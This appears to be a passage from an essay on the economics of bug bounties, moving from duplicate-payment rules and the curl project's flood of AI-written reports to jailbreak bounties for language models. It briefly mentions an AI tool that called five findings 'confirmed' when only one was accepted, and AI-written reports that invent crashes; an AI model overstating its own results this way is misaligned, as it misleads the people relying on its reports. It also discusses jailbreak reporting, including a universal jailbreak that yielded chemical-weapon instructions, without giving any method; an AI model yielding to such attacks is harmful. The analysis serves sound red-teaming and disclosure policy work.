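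Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the current rules of one such contest host. If n people find the same severe flaw, each receives

shares = 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n

For a medium flaw, the 10 becomes a 3. Each tester receives a part of the pot in proportion to their shares. An earlier version used 0.9 instead of 0.85, judging by the worked examples in Code4rena's *Historical info*. The figures in *Prize-pot Distribution*, from Cantina, another contest host, also fit 0.9.

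| People who find the flaw | Shares each, using 0.9 | Shares in total | Shares each, using 0.85 | Shares in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 9 | 4.25 | 8.50 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 8.10 | 2.41 | 7.23 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 6.56 | 1.04 | 5.22 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 3.87 | 0.23 | 2.32 |

Dividing by n splits the reward equally among the finders, and the other factor shrinks the total with each additional finder. Code4rena intends this to reward unique findings and resist Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as several. If the total didn't shrink, a sole finder would lose nothing by reporting the flaw twice under different names, and a finder with one rival could raise her share from a half to two thirds by doing the same.

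The reduction solves this problem only when the tester is the sole finder. Under the 0.9 rule, a sole finder who files twice gets 9 shares instead of 10. If one other person has reported the flaw, a tester gets 4.5 shares for one report but 5.4 (2 × 2.7) for two reports under different names. Under the 0.85 rule, filing twice still lowers a sole finder's total, from 10 to 8.5, and raises the total of a tester with one rival, from 4.25 to 4.82.

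A tester usually won't know whether a rival has found the same flaw. If there is at most one rival, filing twice raises her expected payout when the chance of a rival is above 53% under the 0.9 rule, or above 73% under the 0.85 rule. A factor of 0.75 would remove the gain from filing twice against one rival, and 0.5 would remove it against any number. But at 0.5, three honest finders would get only 0.83 shares each.

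These calculations assume each share has a fixed value. In a real pot, a sole finder who files twice slightly reduces the total number of shares, so each remaining share is worth more and she loses less than 15%. If hers were the only flaw in the contest, she would collect the whole pot whether she filed once or twice.

Code4rena also gives a 30% bonus to whichever report it selects for publication. This makes cheating less attractive to a good writer. If her report would win the bonus anyway, and one other person has reported the flaw, she gets 5.53 shares for submitting one report and 5.54 for submitting two. The bonus also discourages thin reports, because contestants compete to write the best report rather than the first. Judges can cut a report to 25%, 50% or 75% of the usual credit if it fails to identify how serious the flaw is. Code4rena makes an exception for "live criticals", where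 it restricts payment to encourage prompt reporting.

Easy flaws are less attractive to testers under this rule than under first-only pay. For the ten testers in the earlier example, the table gives each tester's average pay as a fraction of the full reward for a flaw.

| Rule | Easy flaw | Hard flaw | Easy ÷ hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Pay the first, or split equally | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
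| Split using 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.039 | 1.7 |
| Split using 0.85 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 1.4 |

The effect is large when many people find the same flaw. In one of Code4rena's sample calculations, the only person to find one severe flaw earns about $4,800, while 19 people who find another share about $200. Someone in that group with full credit but no bonus earns $17. Filing under a second name would earn her roughly $10 more, which hardly seems worth the trouble, but $17 also seems too little to motivate an honest report.

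If 19 people can find a flaw, attackers probably will too, so the buyer needs at least one good report of it. But if every contestant assumes that someone else will write that report, the buyer may not get one.

One way to avoid this is to buy the easy flaws separately. Code4rena used to begin each contest with a one-hour "bot race" between automated tools. It shared the winning tool's report with everyone and excluded the flaws in it from the rest of the contest, so it didn't have to pay 100 people for the same issue. It has since stopped accepting bot reports. An AI developer could give testers a list of attacks it already knew about, though the list might leak.

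Another way is to encourage people to work together, which is Code4rena's secondary goal. Two people who find the same severe flaw separately get 4.25 shares each, but as a team they would get 5 each. Cuevas and colleagues held focus groups with the top five teams in a 2019 online hacking competition in which 18,201 teams solved at least one problem. These teams divided the work by speciality, which reduced duplicated effort. But they were solving puzzles written by the organisers, and the researchers didn't speak to unsuccessful teams, so the study doesn't show that teams would find more flaws in a bounty.

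Contests between AI programs especially need protection against copies, because an operator can easily run the same program twice. AgentArena hosts audit contests for such programs, and its *Reward Distribution* gives a severe finding a weight of 16 and subtracts 1 for each duplicate. If each report then carries the full remaining weight, two copies would get 15 each, for a total of 30 instead of 16. A small penalty therefore does little to discourage copies unless the reports also have to share the reward.

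All these rules require the buyer to tell when two reports describe the same flaw, which is difficult with jailbreaks. If triage wrongly merges two different flaws under first-only pay, one tester loses her whole fee and the other loses nothing, while under the 0.85 rule each loses more than half of her fee.

### How common duplicates are

The rates below come from software testing, and they vary widely.

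| Where | Period | Duplicates | Reports counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | September 2008 to September 2022 | 3,905 | 25,358 valid reports | 15% |
| Firefox | January 2012 to September 2022 | 1,262 | 6,066 valid reports | 21% |
| Bugcrowd | To March 2015 | 12,486 | 32,437 submissions | 38% |
| Bugcrowd | To March 2016 | 19,574 | 54,114 submissions | 36% |
| Baidu CrowdTest | Published 2018 | Not given | All test reports, on average | 82% |

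The browser figures, from Atefi and colleagues, include reports by the companies' own staff. The Bugcrowd figures, from eWeek's *Average Bug Bounty Payout Now Over $500, Bugcrowd Finds* (2016), are running totals, so the second row includes the first. In the 12 months between the two rows, about 33% of new submissions were duplicates. Cuevas and colleagues give a general range of 30–40% for bug bounties, which fits Bugcrowd's figures.

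Bugcrowd's share of duplicates looks much worse than the browsers' partly because the comparison excludes invalid reports. Of Bugcrowd's submissions up to March 2016, 24,516 were invalid and only 9,963 were valid and new. Excluding the invalid ones, as the browser figures do, raises the share of duplicates from 36% to 66%. Bugcrowd's testers may also have been looking for similar things. Cross-site scripting accounted for 66% of the submissions that Bugcrowd had sorted by type by then.

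Limiting a programme to invited testers may not reduce duplicates by much. When Bugcrowd was smaller, SecurityWeek reported that 18% of submissions to the platform's public programmes were useful, about 40% were duplicates and 35% were invalid. In its invitation-only programmes, 36% were useful and 26% were invalid, so up to 38% could have been duplicates, almost the same share as in the public programmes. That remainder is only a rough guide, because the published shares for public programmes add up to about 93%.

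The highest rate is from *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting* (2018), which studied a Chinese platform where companies give testing tasks to paid workers. The workers were given the same software and tasks, so they were likely to find the same bugs. An employee needed almost a full working day to check 500 reports by hand, and the platform received more than 1,000 a day.

A high duplicate rate doesn't mean testers find most flaws more than once. If ten people report one flaw and an eleventh reports another, 9 of the 11 reports (82%) are duplicates, but only one of the two flaws has been found more than once. Between 4% and 12% of the browser flaws had a second finder, depending on the release. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) analyzed more than 2,600 software vulnerabilities and concluded that independent rediscovery was more common than the 1–9% reported in earlier research.

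Atefi and colleagues use rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws are to find, and these estimates can help a buyer decide which flaws to fix first. A buyer that discards duplicate reports without counting them loses this information.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Duplicate reports can also help a buyer estimate how many flaws nobody has found. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Researchers catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more fish and see what fraction have marks.

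Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all flaws, its own 30 must be 30% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain. This estimate is rough because the teams have only 12 flaws in common. Even if all the method's assumptions were true, a 95% interval for the total number of flaws would run from about 65 to 130.

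The most doubtful assumption is that the second team is no more likely to find the flaws the first team found than any others. Suppose there are 20 easy flaws and 150 hard ones. If both teams go after the easy ones, they will find many of the same flaws even though many hard ones remain.

| Kind of flaw | True number | First team finds | Second team finds | In common | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
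| Easy | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| Hard | 150 | 25 | 18 | 3 | 150 |
| All flaws together | 170 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

The combined estimate misses 70 of the 170 flaws. Separate estimates would be correct, but the buyer usually can't sort flaws by difficulty before anyone has found them. The estimate will also be too low if testers share tips. It can be too high if teams have different specialities, because they will find fewer of the same flaws than two teams searching independently.

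Paying only for the first report introduces another error. A tester who suspects that someone has already reported her flaw has no financial reason to report it, and on some platforms doing so risks her reputation. If the second team doesn't report 6 of the 12 shared flaws, its list shrinks to 24, with 6 also on the first team's list. The estimate rises to 40 × 24 / 6 = 160, although the model hasn't changed. If the second team withholds all 12, the formula gives no estimate because it divides by zero.

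In the last example, the 160 is close to the true 170 only because two mistakes nearly cancel out. The buyer can't know that, since it can't see how many duplicates the testers didn't report.

Capture–recapture has had mixed results with paid testers. *Crowdtesting* (2018) compared eight ways of deciding when to close a testing task, using 218 tasks from a large Chinese platform. Some used capture–recapture, and others tracked how quickly new bugs arrived. Capture–recapture models borrowed from software inspection did not work well, and the most straightforward method, which followed the trend in new bugs, could perform best. The platform still began using M0, the usual name for the simplest capture–recapture model, alongside the trend. The study covered ordinary software bugs, not jailbreaks.

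A buyer that wants to use the method should pay two teams to search separately and ask each for its complete list. In an open bounty, it could pay a small fee for duplicates. At $20 each, duplicates would add an average of $82 to the $280 bill in the ten-tester example. But the fee would raise the easy flaw's advantage over the hard one from 2.5 to 3.4, and anyone with a second account could report the same flaw again for another $20.

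## What happens when reports become cheap to produce?

A tester often has a finding she isn't sure about. Let p be the chance that triage accepts her report, F the fee, c the cost of writing the report and k the penalty if triage rejects it. On average, she gains by filing when

pF > c + (1 − p)k

Suppose rejection itself costs her nothing, so k is zero. With a $500 fee and a 2% chance of acceptance, pF is $10, so any report that costs less than $10 to write is worth filing. If a report takes her four hours and she values her time at $25 an hour, it costs $100, and she needs a 20% chance of acceptance to break even. If an AI model writes it for $1, she needs a 0.2% chance.

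The buyer still has to check the report.

triage cost per confirmed flaw = cost of checking one report ÷ confirmation rate

If checking a report costs $300 and 5% of reports are valid, the buyer spends $6,000 on triage for each confirmed flaw, twelve times the $500 fee. A report that costs $1 to produce and has a 2% chance of being valid earns the tester $9 on average. It costs the buyer an average of $310, including the fee, so the buyer loses money unless a valid flaw is worth at least $15,500.

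Checking a finding can cost far more than producing it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents each. Checking them, at half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, came to $128,000, or about $36 each. The vendor may have picked the example to impress, but even if the true ratio were ten times smaller, someone could submit the whole list at little cost.

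AI can also make a bad report slower to reject. Stenberg wrote in *curl bug-bounty stats* in October 2024 that his team could usually dismiss rubbish in a few minutes, but that a long, good-looking report could take much more time to disprove. In December 2023, someone sent him a neat report of a memory error with a proposed fix. He read the code three times and couldn't find the error. He questioned the reporter, got a series of confused answers that he suspects an AI model wrote, and closed the report that afternoon.

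### The curl bounty

Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars, televisions and servers. His posts are the most detailed public account of how easily produced reports affected a bounty, but they give only the buyer's side.

The project began its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and had received 477 reports by October 2024. The team confirmed 73 of them, or about 15%, as vulnerabilities. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described neither. The bounty paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Rewards totaled $84,260, an average of $177 per report received. A newcomer could expect less than that, because 27 people had earned all 69 rewards, and one of them had earned 25.

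In 2025 the confirmation rate fell below 5%. Stenberg mainly blamed "AI slop", fluent reports of flaws that didn't exist. One example in his talk included a made-up debugging session showing a crash in a function that curl doesn't have. He also thought that human reporters were doing worse, and that hunters might have already found the easy flaws in the first five years.

The project stopped paying on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. It also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Fewer reports arrived, but Stenberg mentioned in the 12 February 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that some slop was still coming in with no prospect of pay. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March without bringing back the rewards.

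Then the number of reports rose again, but their quality improved. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that the confirmation rate was back to 15–16%. More of the reports not confirmed as vulnerabilities also described real bugs. The table shows what this would mean for a buyer that spends $300 checking each report, assuming confirmation rates of 5% in 2025 and 15.5% by April.

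| | 2025 | The same length of time in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 | 31 |
| Other reports | 95 | 169 |
| Cost of triage | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Triage cost per confirmed vulnerability | $6,000 | about $1,900 |

Each confirmed vulnerability took much less work, but the total work doubled. It probably more than doubled, because better reports take longer to assess. Stenberg says each one takes from hours to days. By May he was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife was worried about his working hours.

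The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. The maintainers felt relief within days, according to Stenberg (2026). When the closure ended, he knew of no harm from it but said it was too early to be sure. But the relief didn't last, and in late October about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to post any flaw of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. It doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share that work. In November, he invited outsiders to challenge the team's decisions (*Scrutinize our assessments*, 2026). Under its current policy, curl still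 pays nothing for reports.

### Did ending the rewards help?

Stenberg credits better tools for the recovery. When someone on social media asked what the project had changed, he replied as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The project had stopped paying a month before the recovery began, but there are good reasons to believe him about the tools. The number of reports doubled after the payments ended. When he asked maintainers of other open-source projects whether they were seeing the same trend, people from 27 projects said yes, including Firefox, which pays for bugs. He calls this poll unscientific, and maintainers with a lot of reports were probably the most likely to answer.

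Bounties alone don't explain the bad reports of 2025. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report numbers stayed mostly flat or fell slightly over the year in which curl's rose sharply. Stenberg says he doesn't know why curl had it worse, but he still suspects that money was a large part of the problem. He may be right if something else, such as curl's fame, drew people who wanted quick money to curl first.

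Paying programmes had trouble in the spring, just as curl's reports were improving. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. Testers everywhere could use similar tools, so the paying programmes may have got more bad reports because they paid. Access to code may also explain the difference. curl's code is public, so an AI tool can read it and test its own claims, while a tester who attacks a phone company's website usually can't see the code and has to guess more.

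Better tools probably explain the rise in volume and most of the rise in quality. Ending the rewards may have deterred some people who would have sent a made-up report in the hope of getting $500. The curl record can't show how many, because the project dropped its rewards and changed platforms at the same time, and the tools improved soon afterwards.

It does show that F isn't only money. A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, and researchers value the credit. After the curl team rejected one person's report, that person appealed to MITRE, which rules on disputes over CVEs. The dispute ran from February to June, and Stenberg had to explain the same decision three times. MITRE sided with curl. Companies want the credit too. AISLE (2026), a firm with an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, announced that it had found 18 of the 24 CVEs in curl's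 October release. An Anthropic employee, using the company's new scanner, reported the most serious flaw in that release. curl didn't pay for any of this work, though presumably someone else did.

### When valid reports outrun repairs

The Internet Bug Bounty ran into trouble with valid reports. Software companies had financed this fund since 2012 to reward people who found flaws in open-source programs, and it had paid curl's rewards for several years. It stopped taking new submissions in March 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the fund had awarded more than $1.5 million, with 80% of its payouts for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. HackerOne said AI was making discovery faster and broader, and that the balance between finding and fixing flaws had to change.

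The 80/20 split between finder and project made sense when finding a flaw was the hard part. If the finder's $500 was the 80% share, the project received $125 towards the repair. The project's developers still had to check the claim, write the fix and publish a warning.

Suppose a team can fix ten flaws a month and receives 30 valid reports. At $500 each, it pays $15,000, including $10,000 for reports of flaws it can't fix that month. The extra reports have some value because they let the team choose the worst flaws to fix first. But the other 20 flaws stay open, and attackers with the same AI tools may find them too. The team would probably do better to spend the $10,000 on another developer's time.

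Node.js, one of the projects whose report numbers had stayed flat, also stopped paying bounties. Its notice was titled *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

Google kept its bounties but changed the rewards. SecurityWeek reports that the top Android reward rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, and that Google now prioritizes the kinds of flaws that AI tools struggle to find. Google also encourages testers to include a proposed fix. For flaws in most parts of the Linux kernel, the core of Android, it wants proof that an attack works on its devices. It also reduced some rewards and bonuses for Android and Chrome, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google expects to pay more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025 (SecurityWeek), so it seems to be planning for many more valid reports.

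Lower fees reduce what a buyer pays for valid reports, but they do little to stop bad ones. If a bad report costs $1 to write and has a 2% chance of acceptance, filing it is profitable on average at any fee above $50, and few skilled testers would work for less than that.

Asking for proof is more promising. A tester who has to build a working demonstration will usually discover if a flaw isn't real. If it is real, the demonstration takes her some extra hours but makes acceptance much more likely. A demonstration also saves the buyer work. If it cut the cost of checking a report from $300 to $60, and 5% of reports were confirmed, triage would cost $1,200 per confirmed flaw instead of $6,000. Stenberg asks curl's reporters for a script that triggers the flaw, and preferably a fix.

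### Making a rejected report cost something

A buyer can also raise k, the penalty for a rejected report. Rearranging the filing condition gives the lowest chance of acceptance at which a tester should file:

p > (c + k) / (F + k)

The simplest penalty is a deposit that the tester gets back if triage accepts her report. The figures in the table are based on an assumed cost of $1 to write the report.

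| Deposit | Lowest chance worth filing, $500 fee | Lowest chance worth filing, $5,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| $10 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| $100 | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| $500 | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Even a $10 deposit makes a report with a 2% chance of acceptance unprofitable at the lower fee. An honest tester with a 60% chance would lose an average of $4 per report through rejections and collect an average of $300 in fees. At the higher fee, the buyer needs a much larger deposit, because one fee covers the deposits lost on many rejected reports. If fees vary by severity tier, the deposit would have to rise with the severity the tester claims.

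The deposit should discourage testers from submitting reports that aren't worth checking. If a valid flaw is worth $3,500 to the buyer, the fee is $500 and checking a report costs $300, the buyer gains from reading a report when its chance of being valid is above 10% ($300 ÷ ($3,500 − $500)). A deposit of about $54 would give the tester the same threshold for submitting it.

Deposits are awkward to collect. People had often suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report, but Stenberg preferred to drop the bounty, because taking payments from many countries and handling refunds and complaints would create more work. A fee would also put off some people who had found real flaws. A refundable deposit would be fairer, but it would still involve the paperwork. If the buyer kept forfeited deposits, it would also have another reason to reject reports, and some hunters already suspect companies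 of looking for excuses not to pay. The buyer could give the forfeited deposits to charity instead.

Reputation scores can penalize bad reports without charging reporters money. When curl rejected a report as not applicable, HackerOne lowered the reporter's score. In 2024 Stenberg considered this a mild deterrent, but by January 2026 he had concluded that reputation and HackerOne's other settings weren't enough. The score gave him little warning in the December 2023 case, because that reporter's reputation was decent. The penalty could also create more work, because some reporters argued for a different label that wouldn't lower their score.

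A newcomer has little reputation to lose, and someone with a bad score can open another account. A buyer can respond by accepting reports only from people with a high enough score, as Node.js has done on HackerOne. This excludes beginners as well as cheats. Most reports to projects like curl come from people reporting to the project for the first time, according to Stenberg, though some of them may have built up a score elsewhere.

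Submission limits work differently, because a weak report uses up a place that the tester could have given to a stronger one. Suppose an AI tool gives her 100 possible flaws, whose chances of being real range from 1% to 40%. Without a limit and with k at zero, she might as well send them all. If she can send only one at a time, she has a reason to work out which is best, doing some of the sorting otherwise left to triage.

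The Linux kernel's developers now require a reporter to send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending any others, according to It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*. If she doesn't answer questions within seven days, the developers will probably drop the report.

The kernel's rule seems better than a permanent cap, which would slow down the best reporters too. AISLE says it sent curl 29 findings in August and that 28 were valid. Under the kernel's rule, every report after the first would have waited only until someone had looked at the first. Like reputation, the rule depends on knowing who is behind each account, because one person with 100 accounts could send a first report from each.

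A buyer could also cut the pay of testers who are often wrong, for example by multiplying each tester's total fees by the share of her reports that are accepted. A tester who files 100 reports and has two accepted would earn $1,000 without this rule. With it, she would earn 2% of that, or $20, which doesn't cover the $100 she spent writing the reports.

But the rule penalizes careful testers. Suppose a tester has had nine of ten reports accepted and has earned $4,050 (nine fees of $500, multiplied by 90%). Another accepted report would raise that to $4,545, and a rejected one would lower it to $3,682. On average, she loses money by reporting a finding with less than a 43% chance of acceptance, even if it might be very serious. The careless tester can get around the rule by filing each of her 100 reports from a separate account. The two accounts whose reports are accepted then have perfect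 records, and she collects the full $1,000.

The buyer could be more lenient and cut pay only when a tester's confirmation rate falls below, say, 10%. Good testers could then risk some rejections. But a tester with ten accepted reports could also send 90 worthless ones before the rule affected her pay. A deposit avoids this problem because it charges for each rejected report separately.

### Cheap reports about language models

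A buyer can have a program replay a reported jailbreak by sending the same prompts to the same model, without anyone reading the report. A made-up transcript would usually fail this test. The curl project does something similar for changes to its code, which have to pass about 200 automatic checks before a person needs to look at them. Stenberg says this has kept bad contributions from taking up much human time.

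Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 reports of jailbreaks, of which 50 are serious enough to confirm. Replaying costs $1 per report and eliminates 700 of them. An expert then judges the other 300 at $300 each. The total is $91,000, or $1,820 per confirmed violation, compared with $6,000 if the expert had judged all 1,000 reports.

The saving may not last. Testers with access to the model can replay their own attacks before filing, and they have an incentive to send only the ones that work. If all 1,000 reports pass the replay and still only 50 are serious, the buyer pays $6,020 per serious report.

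Reports to curl have changed in much this way. Stenberg's team used to spend its time on reports of crashes that never happened. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that reports made with AI are now typically accurate but too wordy. It is harder to decide whether the problems they describe matter to anyone's security. In one week in April, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, and *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 says that people tend to report ordinary bugs and unclear documentation. Many newer reports depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

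AI tools also have trouble judging whether a finding is a real vulnerability. In May, someone used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to search curl's code, and it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

The equivalent for a language model is a prompt that reliably produces rude text or instructions anyone could find in a library. The prompt will work every time it is replayed, and an AI system could produce thousands like it. A person still has to decide whether the answer is dangerous, and in biology that may take an expert who is hard to find. An automated grader would be cheaper, but testers would learn to tailor their reports to it.

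Penalties should therefore depend on why a report failed. A tester can check whether her jailbreak works, so it seems fair for her to lose a deposit if the jailbreak fails the replay. Honest testers would still lose some money by chance. If a real attack fails the replay one time in six, a $54 deposit would cost its finder about $9 on average. Losing a deposit because the buyer disagrees about the harm is harder to defend, and it would discourage testers from reporting the uncertain cases that the buyer may most need to see.

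Limits and reputation should work better in private jailbreak programmes than in open software bounties. Anthropic picks its testers from applicants, so they can't easily return under another name. Its early bounty received 113 reports, a manageable number, but it ran before AI tools for finding flaws were as good as they are now.

Handling minor findings in public would be riskier for an AI developer than for the curl team, which can merge a fix as soon as it works. A jailbreak that only retraining can fix might stay usable for months after someone posted it.

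## What goes unreported, and what can the results say about a model's safety?

A tester who attacks a model for 40 hours without success could still tell the developer which attacks failed and which came close. But a useful write-up might take her another three hours, and a buyer that pays per finding would pay nothing for it. She also has little reason to tell other testers, since they are her competitors. If 20 of them each spend ten hours on the same failed attacks, her notes could have saved most of those 200 hours.

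The buyer can reconstruct some of this work from logs. Anthropic gives accepted testers a separate route to the model, so it can presumably log their prompts, as the organisers of the OLMo bounty did. But logs are a poor substitute for testers' notes. Ten thousand prompts might contain 50 ideas or rewordings of a single idea, and the logs omit anything a tester tried on another company's model or dismissed without trying.

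Testers may not report near misses because they hope to turn them into something better. OpenAI's biology bounty pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. Suppose the test has five questions, as it did in April, and a tester's prompt gets answers to four. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of getting the fifth, continuing to work on the prompt is worth $10,000 on average, ignoring her time. OpenAI may pay something for a partial win, but it could then block the technique. Unless she expects more than $10,000 for the partial win, she does better not to report it yet, and OpenAI may never learn of it if she fails to get the fifth answer.

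### Harms outside the price list

Testers also have no financial incentive to report harms that a bounty doesn't cover. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all define their programmes too narrowly. For example, OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes forbidden content because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". The post favours paying for reports of these cases anyway when the information is dangerous.

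Google gives a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this reason in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, saying that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if they are wrong, the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is mainly a reason not to pay for every example, and a developer that can't fix a problem quickly should still want to know about it.

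Unpaid reporting channels don't always work either. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried the feedback options in Google's product and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. They are campaigning for a new reporting system and presumably picked examples that support it, but ignoring a report about a chemical weapon is still hard to excuse.

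Other companies leave similar gaps. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 71% included prompt injection in their scope, 45% harmful output, 27% jailbreaks and 17% hallucinations. Yet most of the 320 public incidents they reviewed involving these vendors concerned content safety. Journalists and users contribute to the incident database, and they are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a stolen model, so the true mismatch between policies and incidents may be smaller.

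The forum post also objects to OpenAI's rule that a reported attack must work at least half the time. An attack that works 10% of the time would still hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that encountered it. OpenAI considers less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the tester can show that the success wasn't a fluke, which answers part of the objection.

When the post appeared, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the recent average reward was $250, the minimum. The author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be rejecting reports to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so six rewards may not be as few as they seem.

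### Secrecy and silence

A tester who is willing to publish her failed attempts unpaid may still need permission. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need consent to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or any other information about the programme. Someone who searched for 200 hours without success therefore probably can't publish an account of it without consent. Anthropic may publish any data that participants submit. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

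The public therefore learns about these searches mainly when the developer decides to describe them. A developer has more reason to publicise a bounty that nobody won than one that several people won. The results of Anthropic's eight-level challenge did come out, however, even though four teams beat it.

Some secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the non-disclosure agreements still apply after the fix. They also quote a commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought such an agreement was "a lot to ask". This is only one person, but a bounty's results can't include jailbreaks that people deterred by the agreement would have found.

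Secrecy causes another problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found that a researcher who discovers a shared flaw has to report it separately to each company, on forms that require different information. If only one company pays, she has no financial reason to tell the others, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements leave it unclear whether she is allowed to. Longpre and colleagues built a free tool that sends one report, about any kind of flaw, to several organisations, but testers still have to care enough to use it.

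Nine of the 12 systems in the survey allow public disclosure. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which pays nothing, is much more open than its biology bounty. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the jailbreak after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

### Holding a jailbreak back

A tester can also delay a report to earn more from it. Google used to run Pwnium, an annual contest with prizes for serious attacks on Chrome. Google (2015) replaced it with year-round rewards, partly because it thought anyone who found a prize-worthy attack would very likely wait for the next contest. In a passage quoted in Sophos' *google turns pwnium into an all year unlimited rewards bug hunting contest* (2015), Google explained that waiting left users exposed and put the finder at risk of losing the prize to someone else. This was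 Google's judgement of the incentive, not a count of people who had waited.

AI bounties can reward waiting too. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026, the increase also applied to jailbreaks of the older GPT-5.5. Anyone who had found one in June and waited a few weeks could have earned $50,000 instead of $25,000. But she would have been gambling. Let s be the chance that her jailbreak would still work and nobody else would have claimed the prize. If she thought there was a 30% chance of the reward doubling, she should have waited only if

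s × (0.3 × $50,000 + 0.7 × $25,000) > $25,000

which requires s to be above 77%. If OpenAI had announced the increase in advance, 50% would have been enough.

She might also spread one discovery over several payments. Imagine that she has five versions of a jailbreak and the buyer pays $5,000 for each novel one. If she submits all five together, triage will probably treat them as one finding. If she submits one, waits for the fix and then tries the next, she may be paid again. Suppose each fix has a 60% chance of leaving the remaining versions intact. Her average earnings are

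$5,000 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴) ≈ $11,500

Meanwhile, the developer sees what looks like a series of separate discoveries and may believe after each one that it has fixed the problem.

These are predictions about AI testers, not documented cases. The forum post and Barton-Cooper and Gleave both describe people who do nearly the opposite and publish jailbreaks on social media for fun or attention. That is also a failure to report to the developer, and a more dangerous one if the jailbreak is powerful, but the developer can at least find out about it.

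### Why a count of findings isn't a failure rate

Suppose two developers each paid for 20 confirmed violations, but testers made 1,000 attempts against the first model and 100,000 against the second. The success rates were 2% and 0.02%, but someone who knows only the number of payments can't tell which model was harder to break. These rates also come from people who were trying to cause violations, so the rates in ordinary conversations could be far lower.

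The number of findings also depends on how much each one pays. Google received 37% more bug reports a month after it raised its rewards in 2024, but that increase doesn't mean its software had become worse.

Leaving out failed searches can distort estimates of how hard a model is to break. Say ten testers try. Two succeed after 20 hours each, and eight give up after 50 hours each. A developer that reads only the successful reports will conclude that a jailbreak takes 20 hours. Counting everyone's time gives

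(2 × 20 + 8 × 50) ÷ 2 = 220 hours per success

which is 11 times as long. Unreported failures therefore make a model look easier to break than it is, while withheld jailbreaks make it look harder. A developer that lacks both kinds of information can't assume that the errors cancel out.

### When every attempt fails

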